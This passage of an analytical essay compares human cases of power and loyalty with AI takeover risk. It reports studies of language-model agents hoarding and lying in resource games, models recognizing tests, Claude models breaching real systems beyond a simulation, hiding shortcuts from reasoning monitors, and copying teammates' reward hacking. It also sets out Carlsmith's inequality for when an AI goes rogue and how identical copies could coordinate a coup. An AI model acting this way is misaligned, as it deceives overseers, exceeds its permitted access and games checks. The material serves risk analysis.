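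Greed doesn't fully explain the collapses, because they also hurt the king. Four equal copies of GPT-4o-mini earned $1,032 in total, or about $258 each. With a king, the four earned $42 in total. A selfish king with any foresight would have kept the pool from collapsing. In a separate test, GPT-4o-mini chose a sustainable amount every time, so it could work out the right answer but didn't act on it.

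GPT-4o and o3 did better, but in the runs Borah illustrates, their kings took little until the final round and then took a large share. A selfish agent that planned ahead would do the same, so their earlier restraint is weak evidence of good motives.

Borah also compares the models with 19 people who played king for a single round, but the comparison is unreliable because the human figures are inconsistent. The human kings reportedly took an average of $18.16 from the pool, close to the $17.40 that GPT-4o took in its first round and far below GPT-4o-mini's $72.60. But the human peasants reportedly left only $13.41 in the pool, less than the kings took from it, so at least one of the two human figures must be mislabeled.

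### Status and help with gaining power

Some experiments measure how models respond to others' power. Vijjini, Manjunath and Chaturvedi (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Mirror Socio-Cognitive Effects in Power-Asymmetric Conversations?*, gave six models roles such as school principal and teacher. Persuasion succeeded 1.6 to 6.4 percentage points more often when the persuader had the higher status. Models also complied more often with harmful requests when these came from a superior, with GPT-4.1's compliance rate rising from 6.1% to 9.8%. An AI system with authority over other AI systems might therefore find them slightly easier to misuse, but the study doesn't test whether it would try.

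In *PowerBench*, Martorell, Brau and colleagues (2026) asked 24 models for help with shifting power. The models refused 3.1% of requests when the user would gain power without taking it from anyone, and 23.6% when the user would take it from someone else. For these power grabs, the refusal rate rose from 13.8% when the target was one person to 41.3% when it was a whole society. The odds of refusal roughly doubled when the user claimed to be an AI agent.

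This is some evidence that AI systems wouldn't automatically help one another take power. However, they helped with most of the power grabs, none of which specified illegal means. A system that refuses to help another gain power might also still accept power itself.

In a small, informal experiment, a researcher told Claude 3.5 Sonnet that it was superintelligent. It sought power slightly more than the ordinary version did in 30 text adventure games, but the difference could easily be chance. It also refused harmful requests more often, possibly because a system that believes it is very capable expects its help to do more damage. In one case, the ordinary version agreed to write malware because it judged that it couldn't write any that worked.

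### What a role in a prompt can show

Researchers can give a model a role thousands of times and change one detail at a time, which historians cannot do with viceroys. This can reveal bad tendencies, such as a readiness to lie about the size of a pool. Good conduct in a role is weaker evidence, because the tokens have no real value, the researchers can stop the game, and the model may be playing the character the researchers seem to want. Most of the models in these two games were also much less capable than the best models of late 2026.

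More capable models may also recognize a test. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Anthropic found Claude Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2 more aware of their situation than its other recent models. Anthropic also looked inside Mythos 5.2 and, in 43% of audit transcripts, found evidence that the model had treated the situation as a test and let that affect a real choice, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. But cheema objects that Anthropic gave little indication of how much the model's behavior changed, or whether it changed for the better.

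A prompt can also understate a model's power. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four security tests in which Claude models were told they were in a simulation without internet access. A configuration error had connected them to the internet, and the models broke into other organizations' real systems.

Reading a model's reasoning helps only if the model writes down what it is doing. Google reported in its October 2026 account of safety work on Gemini 4 Argon that, after a penalty on written reasoning, a model disclosed fewer shortcuts but took more without mentioning them.

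### Carlsmith's four factors

The four motives that Carlsmith distinguishes fit into one inequality. Let S be an AI's satisfaction with its best legitimate option, A its ambition for what power would bring, I its inhibition about what it would have to do, F its aversion to failure, and s the chance of success. In a simple version of his account, the AI goes rogue when

sA − (1 − s)F − I > S.

Suppose A is 100, F is 200, I is 20 and S is 30. At a 50% chance of success, the left side is −70, which is below S, so the system stays loyal. At a 95% chance, the left side is 65, and the system goes rogue even though its motives are the same. Raising the inhibition, I, to 60 at that same 95% chance would reduce the left side to 25 and keep the system loyal.

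Carlsmith argues that if an AI system could take over very easily by many different routes, it would have little reason to fear failure and could probably find a route that its inhibitions don't cover. It would then go rogue if it preferred the outcome of a takeover, even slightly, to its best legitimate option.

He adds that people don't require one another to be safe with unlimited power, because everyday trust also depends on crime being hard to get away with.

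### What decides whether a human case transfers

Seven features affect how much we can learn about an AI system from a human case. The first three concern failure aversion and the chance of failure, the next two concern ambition and satisfaction, and the last two mainly concern inhibition.

- **Conduct without sanctions.** If an agent has behaved well only while someone could punish it, failure aversion alone could explain its record.
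- **Punishment by peers.** An agent that has escaped its principal may still fear its colleagues.
- **Copies that act alike.** Peers are a weak check if they would all make the same choice.
- **Gains from power.** An agent that already gets most of what it wants from its job has less reason to betray the principal.
- **Selection for seeking power.** If people had to compete for a position, its holders are probably more ambitious than average.
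- **Learning while in power.** Experience in office can weaken an inhibition, or strengthen an ambition.
- **Inspection and retraining.** A principal who can examine an agent's motives can correct a weak inhibition before relying on it.

### Copies that act alike

A coup can be more likely to get enough support from copies of an AI model than from human officers, because the copies may all make the same choice. Suppose a coup needs at least six of ten officers, and each has an independent 10% chance of joining. It will get enough support about once in 7,000 times. If ten copies of an AI model replace the officers, always make the same choice, and choose to join 10% of the time, the coup will get enough support one time in ten.

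Copies also have an advantage, because the chance that at least one of them joins is 10%, compared with 65% for ten independent officers. Using one model may therefore lead to fewer isolated betrayals but far more joint ones, in which no copy stays loyal to raise the alarm.

Copies of an AI model receive different inputs in practice, so they won't always agree. But Carlsmith points out that AI components might coordinate without communicating, if each can work out how the others are likely to reason. Officers planning a coup, by contrast, have to sound each other out, which gives a loyal colleague a chance to report them.

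The evidence from elections is weak. Groups made up of one model never replaced their manager in 27 elections, while mixed groups did so in 4 of 48. Even at the mixed groups' rate, there would be about a 10% chance of no replacements in 27 elections. Seyedin and colleagues also found that agents split their votes among several challengers, so the copies weren't all voting alike.

Agents may also come to act alike by imitating each other. In Vaid's *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026), agents could cheat by writing code to pass a faulty test, although the instructions forbade this. Only 7% cheated when working alone, but 33% did in the first round of teamwork, before they had seen any teammate's work. Vaid traced that rise to a sentence in the team instructions stating that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. Imitation had a separate effect.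 Among agents that rarely cheated alone, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheating accepted.

### Five human cases compared with AI

The last column of the table describes a system that humans no longer effectively control. It is built like today's language models, with many copies and fixed weights.

| Feature | Slave soldiers | Modern armies | Last-term mayors | Dentists | Grown children | AI compared with them |
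|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good conduct without effective sanctions | Often, under their first ruler | In most countries | Partly tested, since courts remain | 72% in Zurich recommended no needless filling | Usually | Worse, because nobody has observed it |
| Punishment by peers | Rare once rival troops had gone | Other officers can resist | Courts and prosecutors | Possible if someone notices | Siblings and courts | Worse, except perhaps than slave soldiers |
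| Acting alike | Shared training, but rival factions | Only if officers expect it | No | No | No | Worse |
| Gains from power | Pay, posts and safety | Pay and office | Money | Fees | Money and free time | Nobody knows |
| Selection for seeking power | Little at purchase, more at promotion | Some | Strong, through elections | Little | None | Perhaps safer than mayors, but nobody knows |
| Learning while in power | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Safer while the weights stay fixed |
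| Inspection and retraining | Mainly in boyhood | Training, but no view of motives | Almost none | Very little | Mainly in childhood | Safer, but only before control is lost |

Counting the cells in the last column would be misleading because some rows matter more than others. If all the copies go rogue together, it will not help much that AI looks safer in some other rows. The rows also affect one another. For example, inspection before release could reveal that the copies share a dangerous tendency, but nobody can retrain them once they are in control.

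Carlsmith thinks being able to inspect AIs is a large advantage. Psychologists can run only a few controlled experiments on a person, and each is slow and limited by ethical rules. Developers can test an AI on a vast number of inputs, change its training and test it again. He thinks it may not be very hard to reach a point where people trust an AI of roughly human ability more than they trust a human to reject a chance to take over the world.

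That seems possible for a system near human level, but the advantage may shrink as systems improve. Carlsmith acknowledges that a more capable AI has dangerous options in more situations, which leaves fewer situations where developers can test it safely. Those tests are also less informative if the system can recognize them.

It is unclear whether selection favors AI models that seek power. Models don't run for office, but developers reward them for completing difficult tasks. A model that acquires extra computing power or avoids interruption may complete more of these tasks, so training could favor power-seeking without anyone intending it. It is also unclear what a model would gain from power. It has no debts to pay or children to support, but more resources make almost any long-term goal easier to achieve.

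Each human case applies to a different situation. Last-term mayors are a useful comparison while courts or other institutions can still punish an AI system. Armies are relevant if several different AI systems can resist one another, and dentists are relevant if people can't judge the work AI does for them. Slave soldiers are the closest comparison when a principal depends on a single kind of AI system for its own protection. The case of grown children is more encouraging because it suggests a restraint can outlast the power of whoever taught it. But nobody knows whether AI training produces anything like a child's attachment to a parent.

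### The case for discarding the analogies

A critic could object that these comparisons are too flexible. If each of the seven features gets a yes or no answer, there are 128 combinations, and five human cases cover at most five of them. People can pick whichever case matches what they already expect, such as the Turkish guards for betrayal or devoted children for loyalty.

There is also no human case of an agent far more capable than everyone around it. An AI system like that might change its conduct because it understood more, without having waited for power or been corrupted by it. For example, it might work out that one of its existing goals conflicts with what its developers want. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as one limitation of its safety case that a model's tendencies might change suddenly with scale.

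These are good reasons not to use the human figures as forecasts. The finding that 28% of Zurich dentists recommended needless fillings can't be used to estimate how many AI systems would cheat their users. But rejecting every analogy would also mean rejecting most of the evidence from AI experiments, because a model managing tokens in a game is only an analogy for a more capable system with real power.

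A human case is more likely to apply to AI if its explanation doesn't depend on something peculiar to humans. For example, mayors may steal more when they no longer fear the voters. The explanation requires only an agent that compares gains with penalties, so it could apply to any AI system that does this. Children care for frail parents partly out of love, so applying that case to AI would require separate evidence that the system has a motive that works the same way.
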